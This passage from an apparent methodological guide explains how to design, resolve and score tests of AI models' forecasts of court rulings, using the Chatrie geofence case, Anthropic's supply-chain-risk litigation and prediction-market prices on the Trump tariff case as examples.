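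The prompt gives some support for strict grading, because it let the products choose "affirm / reverse / other disposition" for each justice, so they could have predicted something other than reversal. But the prompt didn't define "reverse", and practicing lawyers used the same word for the actual ruling. It seems fairer to credit the products with the direction of the result and attribute the remaining mismatch to the prompt's wording.

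"Chatrie wins" is the vaguest of the four. He won in the Supreme Court, but the justices vacated only the appeals court's judgment, so the trial court's conviction was still in place. Justice Alito wrote in dissent that the majority opinion would not change the outcome, because the good-faith exception would still allow the evidence. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Alito is probably right, so Chatrie could serve the same sentence despite his win.

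The "search" wording comes closest to what the Court decided, but grading it takes some inference. The National Law Review grouped the products' reasons broadly, and one group combined an unconstitutional search with poor judicial oversight of the warrant. It said the predictions pointed to a ruling that would require more oversight, especially at the later stages, when officers chose which users to examine more closely. The majority didn't decide that issue. Only Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that those stages violated the Fourth Amendment.

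None of the three products predicted the 6–3 vote, so all three fail a question about the exact count. But each put eight of the nine justices on the correct side. The two that predicted 5–4 wrongly put Justice Kavanaugh in dissent, and the one that predicted 7–2 wrongly put Justice Barrett in the majority.

Even a vote count can be ambiguous, because justices can dissent for different reasons. All three products predicted that Justice Thomas would vote against Chatrie because he would see no protected privacy interest in the data. He did dissent, but he joined only the part of Justice Alito's opinion on why the Court should not have taken the case. The correct answer to a question about how many justices would find that no search occurred would therefore have been two, although three dissented.

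### Endings without a clear winner

The Supreme Court can vacate a judgment without deciding whether it was wrong. The day after *Chatrie*, the justices vacated two other geofence rulings, one from Texas's highest criminal court and one from the Eleventh Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider in light of the new decision, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). In April, they had done the same to a Ninth Circuit judgment in *Smith v. Scott*, in a few lines of the Court's *Order List* (2026). A forecaster who expected the Court to refuse such a petition would be wrong about "Will the Court vacate?" even if the lower court later reached the same result. Question writers should state in the resolution criteria whether these short orders count.

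Mootness can also produce a vacated judgment. If a dispute ends while the Supreme Court is considering it, the justices often vacate the ruling below and order the lower court to dismiss the case, so that neither side is bound by a decision it can no longer challenge. The sample question for *Chatrie* therefore treats this ending separately. A rule for mootness also needs to cover pardons, withdrawn regulations and the death of a party, any of which can end a case before a ruling.

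In ordinary lawsuits, "Will the plaintiff win?" often has no public answer, because a dismissal may result from a private settlement. A tester can avoid guessing by asking which kind of document will end the case. In federal court, a plaintiff can usually drop a suit alone only at an early stage. Later, both sides generally sign an agreed dismissal, or the plaintiff asks the judge's permission. The docket shows each of these, as well as any dismissal the judge grants at the defendant's request.

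A good question on a civil suit could therefore offer five answers: judgment for the plaintiff, judgment or court-ordered dismissal for the defendant, dismissal by the plaintiff or by agreement, any other ending, and still open at the deadline. Whoever resolves the question doesn't need to know whether the defendant paid the plaintiff. But the third answer covers both plaintiffs who were paid and plaintiffs who gave up, so the forecasts won't show whether a model can distinguish between them.

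Dismissals as improvidently granted are too rare to justify a separate question, but the resolution criteria still need a line for them.

A later court can undo a ruling after the tester has scored it. In *Chatrie*, a Fourth Circuit panel held that no search had occurred. The full court reheard the case and split evenly on that issue, and the Supreme Court then held that there had been a search. "Will the Fourth Circuit find a search?" would have resolved "no" after the panel ruled, and a grader who reopened it after the rehearing would have found no majority either way. The simplest rule is that the first qualifying decision settles the question permanently. A tester who wants to forecast the final outcome can instead name the last court that could rule and accept a much later deadline. Under either rule, graders should still be able to correct a clear misreading of the docket.

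### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops Claude, refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as it explains in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, so both cases are *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

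| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and docket number | Federal trial court in Northern California, 3:26-cv-01996 | D.C. Circuit, 26-1049 (later joined with 26-1162) |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
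| Further review | Appeal from the March order sent to the Ninth Circuit, 26-2011 | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

"Will Anthropic win?" would have resolved "yes" in August and "no" in September. Naming a well-known database as the resolution source wouldn't have helped. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which covers the D.C. case, lists the defendant as the prevailing party but marks the case as ongoing. It also gives two different citations for the September opinion. According to its summary, the dissenting judge argued that Anthropic did fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably an error, since it would be an odd reason to dissent from a ruling against the company.

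The same dispute would have made a question about the Pentagon's decision ambiguous. Hegseth announced the designation publicly on 27 February. The formal determination under § 4713 is dated 3 March, the Pentagon notified the company on 4 March, and Anthropic says it did not receive the determination until 19 March. "Will the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk by 28 February?" could be answered yes based on the announcement or no based on the formal determination. A tester has to specify whether the question resolves on the announcement, the signature, delivery or, for federal regulations, publication in the Federal Register, which often comes days or weeks after the agency announces the rule.

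Interim orders create a similar problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* blocked the first designation only "pending final resolution". The D.C. Circuit's refusal to pause the other designation was also temporary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges promised a quick review because they thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Each interim order in this dispute favored the same side as the later ruling, but courts apply different tests at the two stages, so a question about a court "blocking" a policy should specify the stage.

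The August ruling also split by claim and by defendant. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted part of each side's motion and denied the rest. Anthropic won on four of its five claims against at least some of the defendants, and lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. On the claim that agencies had penalized it without legal authority, it won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon and the Treasury. It lost against five others, including NASA, because it had not shown that they had made a final decision.

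Lin granted both Anthropic's motion and the government's motion in part, so "Will the judge grant Anthropic's motion?" and "Will the judge grant the government's motion?" both resolve to "yes" if a partial grant counts and "no" if only a full grant does. She also denied as moot a request to complete the government's record, but only because she had granted the alternative request to consider evidence from outside it. Someone scoring only the denial would record a defeat for a party that had got what it needed. She left the remedy to a separate order, so this ruling would not have settled a question about a permanent injunction.

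All of these questions name a court, a docket number and a single decision, and a ruling can settle each of them:

| Question | Answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 30 September 2026, will the trial court in 3:26-cv-01996 grant Anthropic summary judgment against the Department of War on Count I, which challenges the § 3252 designation? | Yes, on 27 August |
| By 31 December 2026, will the D.C. Circuit panel in 26-1049 set aside the § 4713 designation, in whole or in part? | No, on 25 September |
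| By 31 March 2027, will the full D.C. Circuit agree to rehear 26-1049? | Still open |

The last question still needs a rule for cases where Anthropic withdraws its request or the Pentagon cancels the designation before the court decides. Resolving the question as "No" would work for both. The question would make a good live test because lawyers are publicly forecasting the outcome. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

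These questions are narrower than the one most people care about, whether the Pentagon's contractors can use Claude. A tester could instead ask whether either designation will be in force on 31 March 2027. That would cover rulings, settlements and a reversal by the Pentagon, but the resolver would have to check both courts and any new Pentagon order, which leaves more room for error.

### Two answers or several

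Yes/no forecasts are easy to score and to compare with those from prediction markets and human crowds, which mostly use the same format. But "no" often covers several unrelated outcomes. In the *Chatrie* example, these include an affirmance, a dismissal and a late ruling.

A question with several possible answers keeps different endings of a case separate. For a Supreme Court case, the answers might be affirmed, reversed, vacated, a mixed result, an ending without a decision, and no ruling by the deadline. The model gives each answer a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. If it gives 50% to reversed and 20% to vacated, the tester can add them and compare the 70% with a market that treats both as a win. The tester couldn't recover the two separate probabilities from a 70% forecast on a yes/no question.

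Questions with more possible answers are easier to write badly. The answers must not overlap, but "settled" and "dismissed" do, because many settled cases end in a dismissal. Very rare answers add little information. Separating "reversed" from "vacated" may mostly test whether a model has learned the Court's drafting habits, which is strange to reward when the practical result is often the same.

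For Supreme Court cases, a yes/no question is usually enough if it broadly defines what counts as losing the judgment below. Questions about ordinary lawsuits need several possible answers because so many of these cases end by agreement. Testers who must use yes/no questions for ordinary lawsuits can ask about one motion at a time and specify whether "yes" means "granted in full" or "granted at least in part".

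### Voiding a question or applying a rule

When a ruling fits none of the listed answers, the tester can void the question, meaning no forecasts on it are scored, or apply a rule that assigns an answer anyway. Prediction exchanges have procedures for disputes over the answer, but in a private test the tester usually decides.

Voiding seems cautious, but it can change the result a great deal. Suppose a test has 40 questions. On 35 of them the answers are clear, and the model's mean Brier score is 0.15. On the other five, the model gave 90% to "reversed" and the Court vacated. If vacating doesn't count, the overall score is:

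$$\frac{35 \times 0.15 + 5 \times 0.81}{40} \approx 0.23$$

If vacating does count, it is:

$$\frac{35 \times 0.15 + 5 \times 0.01}{40} \approx 0.13$$

Voiding the five leaves 0.15. A tester who chooses among these after seeing the forecasts can make the same model look mediocre or good.

A void rule written in advance, such as "Void if the Court dismisses the case without deciding it," makes the question conditional. The forecaster should then give the probability that a side wins *if* the Court decides. Such a rule suits rare endings unrelated to the skill being tested. The tester should tell the model about the rule, since a forecaster that counts a dismissal as "no" will reasonably give a lower probability.

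Without such a rule, a tester should resolve any question whose text supports one answer, even if that answer seems unfair. If a question about *Chatrie* had defined "reversed" by the word in the Court's judgment, it should resolve "no", however good a "yes" forecast looks in hindsight. The tester should void a question when its text supports two answers equally well, or when it rested on a false premise, for example because the case had settled before the question opened. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should decide whether to void a question.

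Voided questions, like cases still open at scoring time, are not a random sample. Unusual rulings produce more of them and may also be the hardest to forecast. A published test should therefore list every voided question with its full wording, the reason for dropping it and the forecasts it received. It should also show how the overall score would change under each plausible answer.

### Checking the answers twice

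Resolving a question is a reading task, and people's mistakes in it affect the model's score. If a tester records the wrong answer to 5% of yes/no questions, a forecaster who gave 100% to every true outcome would score 0.05 instead of 0. The errors would also make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If every question is equally likely to be recorded wrongly, events that happen 95% of the time would appear in the records as happening about 90% of the time.

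Double resolution catches much of this. Two people read the resolution source without seeing the forecasts or each other's answers, and a third person settles any disagreement. If each reader is wrong on 5% of 1,000 yes/no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree on about 95 questions and both be wrong on only two or three.

Two readers may well make related mistakes, though. If both relied on Faegre Drinker's summary of *Chatrie*, they would agree that the Court had reversed. Double resolution works much better when both readers start from the court's own document, and it helps if one knows procedure well enough to notice that a judge denied a motion only because it was moot. A language model can serve as one of the two readers, but a second copy of the same model adds little protection because it is likely to misread the same passage.

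The risk is greater when a program writes the questions. A language model can turn news reports or docket entries into hundreds of questions in an afternoon, and if it also resolves them from news reports, the questions may be used without a lawyer ever reading them. A tester can estimate the fault rate by having a lawyer check a random sample and record unclear questions separately from wrong answers. The sample can't be tiny, because even if the lawyer finds no faults in 60 questions, the true fault rate could be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

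The initial disagreement rate is worth publishing along with the final answers. A high rate means careful readers often disagreed about what the questions meant, and the model probably had trouble interpreting them too.

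## Collecting forecasts before the ruling

Once the questions are final, the tester has to decide when to ask them, what the model may read, and how to turn its replies into one probability per question. Any of these choices can change the score, so the tester should set them out in a written plan before collecting the first forecast.

### When to ask and what to freeze

Documents in a court case arrive in a predictable order, which suggests four moments for a forecast.

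| When to ask | What the model can read | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At filing | The complaint or, for an appeal, the ruling under review | Often only one side's account |
| After briefing | Both sides' briefs, plus any from outside groups | In many appeals courts the judges' names are still secret |
| After oral argument | The briefs and the transcript or recording | Some cases have no argument |
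| Just before the decision | Everything on the docket | Nobody outside the court knows the date |

Before each round of forecasts, the tester freezes the documents by saving a copy of everything the model will receive and using only those copies from then on. This gives every model in the test the same record and lets other people repeat the test later, even if the public records have changed. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether cancer drug trials would run to completion. The public registry for these trials replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number once a trial is over, so a later copy contains a strong hint about which trials stopped early.

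For the Supreme Court, Stiglitz used only information available by the end of oral argument. The model received information drawn from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript, but not the date of the ruling, which some earlier studies had used. A divided court may take longer to decide, so the ruling date is a clue no forecaster has on the day of the argument.

Forecasts made after briefing in the federal appeals courts may or may not account for who the judges are, because circuits name their panels at different times. According to Stiglitz, the D.C. Circuit generally names the panel about two months before argument and the Eighth Circuit about one month before, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of argument. A tester who compares circuits should collect forecasts after argument, when the judges' names are public in every circuit.

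To get a forecast from just before the decision, the tester can ask the model on a fixed schedule, such as every Friday, and later pick out the last forecast made before the ruling. Scheduling by the share of a case's duration that has passed doesn't work in a live test, because nobody can say when a pending lawsuit is halfway through. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) used that method on 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, collecting forecasts at five points between 1% and 99% of the way from opening to closing.

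### Fixed documents or open search

Giving a model only frozen documents tests how well it can forecast from the court record and what it learned in training. Stiglitz excluded commentary for this reason, and also because many cases attract hardly any. If the model can search the web, the test measures the model and the search tool as one system. That is closer to how people use these products, but the model may find a law professor's prediction and repeat it. In a test on old cases, it could also find the ruling itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) blocked prediction-market sites and limited searches to pages published before each question's release.

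Search doesn't always improve forecasts. Lee and colleagues ran ten models with and without it, using the same prompt. Search improved every model's overall score but worsened the result in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. On political questions, probably the closest of their five categories to court cases, it worsened the scores of seven of the ten models. Without search, GPT-5.2 had almost the same Brier score on those questions as the market price, and with search its score was 48% worse. Each category had only 30 markets, and the researchers give no margins of error, so the figure for any one model may be partly luck. A tester with the budget should run both versions on the same cases to measure what search contributes.

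### Keeping records and sealing the forecast

For every forecast, the tester should store the exact prompt, the full reply, the date and time, the tools and settings, and the model version that the provider reports, which may differ from the one requested. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash and received answers from its successor, 3.6 Flash, because Google had redirected the old name. Between two rounds of collection in October 2026, Gemini's score for ranking the trials rose from 0.815 to 0.868, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores barely changed between rounds for the two other models that had no such switch and gave stable answers.

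Saving full replies also lets the tester catch errors in how software extracts the answers. In the first round, Fezzi's software took the first number in a short reply and the last in a long one, and misread some replies that began with a trial's code. Court forecasts contain many other numbers, such as docket numbers and vote counts like "5–4". The second round required a final line with the word "ANSWER" and a whole number from 0 to 100, and the software read only that line. The plan also needs a rule for missing answers, since a model may reach its length limit before answering.

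A file date on the tester's own computer proves little, because its owner can change it. There are three common ways to seal a forecast:

- **Publication.** Stiglitz posts live predictions on a public research log. This is the simplest method, but other models may find the forecast through search, and human competitors can copy it.
- **A hash.** A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The tester publishes the hash now and the file after the ruling, and anyone can check that they match. If the file contained only a number from 0 to 100, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and discover the forecast, so the tester should add a long random string.
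- **Deposit.** The tester gives the file to an archive or other third party that records the date and keeps the contents private until the ruling.

None of these methods stops a tester from sealing twenty versions and revealing only the best one. A single sealed file that covers every case, model and prompt in the test makes this much harder, especially if the tester has already published the plan.

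### Asking for a probability

Researchers usually ask the model for a number. In their prompt, Yuan, Alur and colleagues gave the model the forecast date, the resolution date, the question and the resolution criteria. They asked for a probability between 0 and 1, with reasons for and against, and told the model that scoring would penalize overconfidence.

Any hint about base rates in a prompt should fit the type of question. One prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tells the model that most forecasting questions of its kind resolve "no". That may be good advice for news questions, but "Will the Supreme Court reverse or vacate?" usually resolves "yes".

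The answer format also matters, because models asked for one number tend to choose extreme ones. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared single answers with a weighted average of five estimates, where the model gives both the estimates and the weights. The five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most set-ups, it also made the answers respond less to new information. The questions were about everyday scenes and had no true probabilities to check against, so the study can't show which format is more accurate.

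A tester with access to a model's internal word probabilities can take the forecast from those instead of asking the model to state a number. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares the two methods on small open models in EvolveCast, a test of how models revise their forecasts, and finds neither clearly better.

In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each outcome, and a fixed rule combines the estimates into a forecast. Suppose 70% of similar cases end in reversal, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the justices harshly question the side that won in the lower court, and the model estimates that this is twice as likely when they are going to reverse, the odds become 14 to 3, or 82%. Given the same evidence, this method did better on most measures of accuracy and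 calibration than asking for one overall forecast. In court cases, a tester would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, such as when five articles cover the same oral argument.

Models also give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster about events and, separately, about their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the reported squared error corresponds to a total that is typically off by about 22 points. Changing the related forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A second language model, trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasons behind them, improved it by 9.3%. For a court case, the easiest precaution is to ask for the probabilities of all possible dispositions in one prompt and require them to total 100%.

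### Repeating and averaging

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. On 150 trials that Fezzi put to each model six times, the typical standard deviation was about 2 percentage points. But one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switched between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that, across three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, about 96% of the variance came from differences between responses rather than between runs.

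Averaging the runs usually improves the Brier score, and simple algebra shows by how much. For *K* runs on one question with outcome *o*:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-o)^2=(\bar p-o)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The average Brier score of the single runs equals the score of the averaged forecast plus the variance between runs, so averaging lowers the score by exactly that variance. If the runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reduction is a negligible 0.0004. If they are split evenly between 0% and 100%, it is 0.25.

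Yuan, Alur and colleagues cut their forecaster's Brier score by 6.6%, from about 0.152, by averaging ten runs. By the formula, this implies a spread of roughly 10 percentage points between runs, far more than most models in Fezzi's test showed. Their forecaster searched the web and may have found different articles each time, so repetition probably helps more when a model can search. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), using the median of five runs rather than one also generally improved the forecasts, and it changed some models' rankings.

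*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten forecasts per question. Taking the median, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, did about as well as taking the plain average. Having a language model pick the best of the ten barely beat choosing one at random (0.1191 against 0.1199, where lower is better). A model that ran new searches to settle disagreements among the forecasts scored 0.1125.

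The same system then moves its forecasts away from 50% by multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. In one comparison, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It would worsen the forecasts of a model that is already overconfident, so a tester has to choose any correction before the rulings arrive and include the corrected probabilities in the sealed forecast.

Pooling different models is less dependable. In Fezzi's test, a plain average of all four models ranked the trials worse than the best model alone. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) studies two main ways to combine forecasts, a weighted average of the probabilities and a weighted average of their log-odds, with weights learned from past forecasts. With equal weights, forecasts of 50% and 99% combine to about 75% under the first method and 91% under the second. The second method fails if any model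 answers exactly 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite.

An ordinary user who asks once gets a single forecast rather than an average of several, so a test meant to inform such users should also report the average score of single runs.

### From nine votes to one case

Some systems forecast each justice's vote, and the tester has to turn nine probabilities into one for the case. Suppose each justice has a 0.6 probability of voting to reverse. If the votes are independent, the chance of at least five is:

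$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{9-k}\approx 0.73$$

Treating related votes as independent makes the forecast too confident. If nine judges each have a 0.6 chance of voting for one side, that side's chance of winning is 0.73 if the votes are independent but only 0.60 if the judges always vote together. The error can be larger when the individual forecasts are stronger. At 0.8 per vote, the chance is 0.98 with independent votes and 0.80 if the judges always vote together. The error is smaller for three-judge panels, where independent votes at 0.6 give 0.65.

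Justices' votes are related. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a study in which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83% of justices' votes from the other eight votes and the justices' past votes, without using the contents of the case. However, the correlation that matters here is the one that remains after the forecast has accounted for the case. If the model misjudges how the justices see a case, it may be wrong about several of them at once.

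Stiglitz allows for this with a simulation called a one-factor Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each trial draws one random number *M* that all the justices share and a separate number *ε* for each justice, all from a standard bell curve, and combines them:

$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,M+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Justice *i* votes to reverse if *X<sub>i</sub>* falls below the point on the bell curve that has a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the area to its left. Each justice still votes to reverse with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, but a low *M* makes all nine more likely to do so, by an amount that depends on the correlation *ρ*. The program counts the votes, repeats the trial 10,000 times and calculates the share of trials that end in reversal. With that many trials, random error is about half a percentage point.

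| Correlation *ρ* | Nine votes at 0.6 | Nine votes at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Stiglitz chose the correlation using validation data, which are cases set aside for tuning the model. A tester without such data could choose the value that best reproduces the shares of unanimous and 5–4 rulings in past terms.

A single shared number that affects every justice the same way can't represent an ideological surprise, which would push liberal and conservative justices in opposite directions. The tester can model this with a second shared number, added for one bloc and subtracted for the other. The tester can also ask the model directly for the probability of reversal instead of calculating it. A large gap between the calculated and direct probabilities is a good reason to check the correlation.

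### How models revise their forecasts

To measure how much a new document changes a forecast, the tester asks once with the old record and again, in a new conversation, with the document added. If run-to-run noise gives each answer a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so a small change after a new brief may be only noise. Averaging five runs with the document and five without reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.3 points.

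Yuan, Ding and Vlachos collected 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They compared how small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the human crowd revised their forecasts after the news. The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases, and the revisions were often too small. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd almost half the time. Also giving the models all the earlier news mostly made the results worse.

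Newer models seem better at moving their estimates in the right direction, though the evidence comes from an easier task. In Jhang's test, each new sentence clearly made a statement about an everyday scene more or less likely. Estimates moved the right way on average in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, estimates moved less when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" than when it presented the sentence as something the reader had learned. A tester should therefore introduce every new filing with the same neutral words.

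Models can also revise a forecast while researching it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two models and found that their forecasts generally improved between the first and last stages of research, but not steadily. On a question about whether a price would reach $188, one model began at 98% after finding a daily high of $189.33, then fell to 45% as it checked whether that figure satisfied the resolution rules. A forecaster could make a similar mistake by reading that a judge "granted" a motion and missing that the judge granted only part of it. The tester should seal the final answer and keep the earlier ones for analysis.

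### Scoring repeated forecasts on one case

Suppose a model gives a 55% chance of reversal when the Supreme Court takes a case, 65% after briefing and 85% after argument. These forecasts stand for 120, 60 and 120 days, and then the Court reverses. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.20 and the last 0.02. Weighting each score by the number of days its forecast stood gives:

$$\frac{120\times0.2025+60\times0.1225+120\times0.0225}{300}\approx 0.11$$

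A model's first forecast shows how well it predicts a ruling early, which matters most to someone deciding whether to settle or appeal. Scoring only the last forecast rewards a model for knowing what everyone knew by then. The choice of which forecast to score can change whether a model appears to beat the market. Of the ten models that Lee and colleagues tested with search, four beat the market price just after a market opened, and none did just before it closed.

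A time average rewards forecasters who revise promptly, and it suits a contest in which people can change their forecasts at any time. But it depends on how long the court takes to rule. If the justices in the example had taken another 100 days, the average would have improved to 0.09 without any change in the forecasts.

For most tests, it is clearest to report a separate score for each stage and name one of them in advance as the main result. For the Supreme Court, the forecast after oral argument is a sensible choice. If the tester combines several forecasts, averaging within each case first keeps long cases from dominating the result. It also avoids overstating the sample size, since three forecasts on each of 60 cases share only 60 outcomes. When their source had released a question on several dates, Yuan, Alur and colleagues picked one of those dates at random.

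## Using prediction market prices on court cases

Prediction market prices provide public forecasts for some pending cases. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest of these exchanges, both offer contracts on court rulings. A tester can record the price when the model answers and later score the price and the model's forecast against the ruling. The price is a demanding baseline because anyone who spots an obvious mistake in it can make money by correcting it. But it isn't a pure measure of what traders believe, and a model that has seen it can do well by repeating it.

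### Reading a price as a probability

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract does the reverse. Suppose a "yes" contract on a government win costs 40 cents. Someone who puts the chance of a win at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who puts it at 30% expects to gain 10 cents by buying "no" for 60 cents. The price moves as people trade on their opinions, so observers usually treat 40 cents as a 40% probability.

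Fees make prices a slightly less precise measure of probability. If a trade costs 2 cents in fees, nobody gains by correcting a price that is only 1 cent off. *SCOTUSCASE*, Kalshi's template for Supreme Court contracts, also sets a minimum price step of 1 cent, so traders can't price a 0.2% chance differently from a 1% chance.

Thin trading is a bigger problem. The price on an exchange's page may be from the last trade, which could be days old in a quiet market. Suppose the highest offer to buy "yes" is 30 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 44 cents. Any probability from 30% to 44% is consistent with those offers, so the tester should record both numbers and report the range and its midpoint, 37%. One large trader can also move the price a long way in a quiet market.

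Bets on court cases tie up traders' money for months. If a savings account pays 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar a year from now is worth about 96 cents today. Suppose a contract asks whether the government will win a case that ends in a year. Even if everyone knew it would lose, nobody would have a reason to pay more than 96 cents for "no", so "yes" could stay at 4 cents. This inflates the price of long shots in slow cases, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. Near 50 cents, the effect is about the same on both sides and mostly cancels out.

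Some buyers may want insurance more than profit. An importer that would lose money if a tariff survived could sensibly pay 45 cents for "yes" even if it thought the chance was only 40%.

### The market on President Trump's tariffs

The largest legal market as of March 2026 concerned *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose tariffs. Kalshi and Polymarket opened contracts on 2 September 2025 on whether the Supreme Court would rule in favor of the tariffs. The Court agreed to hear the case a week later, according to its entry on Oyez, an online archive of the Court's cases. Traders put more than $10 million into the contracts.

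The government lost on 20 February 2026, so each price in the table has a Brier score equal to its square.

| Date | What happened | Government's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Both sides filed briefs | Mostly 40–50%, with dips into the 30s on Kalshi | About 0.16–0.25 |
| 5 November, morning | Argument was about to begin | About 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 November, during the government's turn | The justices questioned its lawyer | Low of 18% | 0.03 |
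| After argument | | About 25% | 0.06 |
| Early 2026 | Weeks passed without a ruling | Peak in the mid-30s | About 0.12 |

The price hardly moved when the government filed its brief on 19 September or when the challengers filed theirs on 20 October. Traders may have expected the arguments, or few of them may have read the briefs. If few did, a model that reads the briefs may have its best chance of beating the market before oral argument. The price fell by more than half during oral argument, before the challengers' lawyer began speaking.

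Prices later moved without any new legal material. *A Look at Supreme Court Tariff Decision Probabilities, Fed Chair Odds* (Torres, 2025), a commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, put the government's chance at 22% on 15 December and 30% on 26 December, and attributed the rise to Trump's remarks that the Court should uphold the tariffs. *Supreme Court Tariff Odds At 28% Prior To Potential Ruling Tomorrow* (Torres, 2026) reported 21% on 3 January, 45% on 9 January and 28% on 13 January. The 45% figure is well above the mid-30s peak on Kalshi and Polymarket, so a tester should name the exchange and the time for every price.

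The time at which the market price is taken can determine whether the model or the market scores better. A model that gave the government a 30% chance on the morning of the argument would have scored 0.09, better than the market's 0.16 at that time. The same forecast would have scored worse than the market's price from later that day.

One ruling can't show that the market's estimate was well calibrated, though some commentary treated it as evidence of that. The government's loss had a 75% probability if its true chance of winning was 25%, as the market estimated, which is only 1.5 times the probability of a loss if its chance was 50%. If its true chance was 5%, the probability of a loss was 95%, so the ruling on its own favors a forecast more confident of a loss than the market's.

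Checking calibration would take many contracts priced at about 25 cents. Even if the prices were perfectly calibrated, the share of 30 such contracts that resolved "yes" could easily fall anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

### How the exchanges settle legal contracts

Kalshi's template covers "the first opinion or judgement" the Supreme Court issues in a named case before a named date. The contract pays if the Court has ruled as the contract specifies, and later revisions to the opinion don't count. Contracts on major cases need more rules, and for the tariff case Kalshi added some to cover several unusual endings. Polymarket's tariff contract used nearly the same definition of a government win as Kalshi's. The market-tracking site Orrery reproduces the Polymarket contract in *Supreme Court rules in favor of Trump's tariffs?*

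| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Court reverses or vacates the Federal Circuit's ruling that the act doesn't authorize the tariffs | Same, or Court rules that the act authorizes them |
| Court affirms but changes the remedy | "No" | "No" |
| Case settles or ends without a merits decision | "No" | "No" |
| Resolution source | Supreme Court | "A consensus of credible reporting" |
| Who decides | Exchange staff | Holders of a cryptocurrency, if someone challenges the proposed answer |

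"No" therefore covered both a ruling against the tariffs and several outcomes in which neither side won. If traders saw a 25% chance of a government win and a 5% chance of an outcome with no winner, they saw a 70% chance of a ruling against the tariffs. Subtracting the 25% price from 100% gives 75%, which would be the wrong baseline for a model that forecast "affirmed".

A Kalshi staff member decides whether events meet the criteria, according to *Mantic Monday*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets. The exchange can start a formal review of any outcome "at its sole discretion". A 2024 amendment to Kalshi's rulebook lets the exchange set a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides when it can't determine the answer, so "yes" might pay an amount between $0 and $1. A tester who scores the model against the exchange's answer would then have no 0 or 1 to use.

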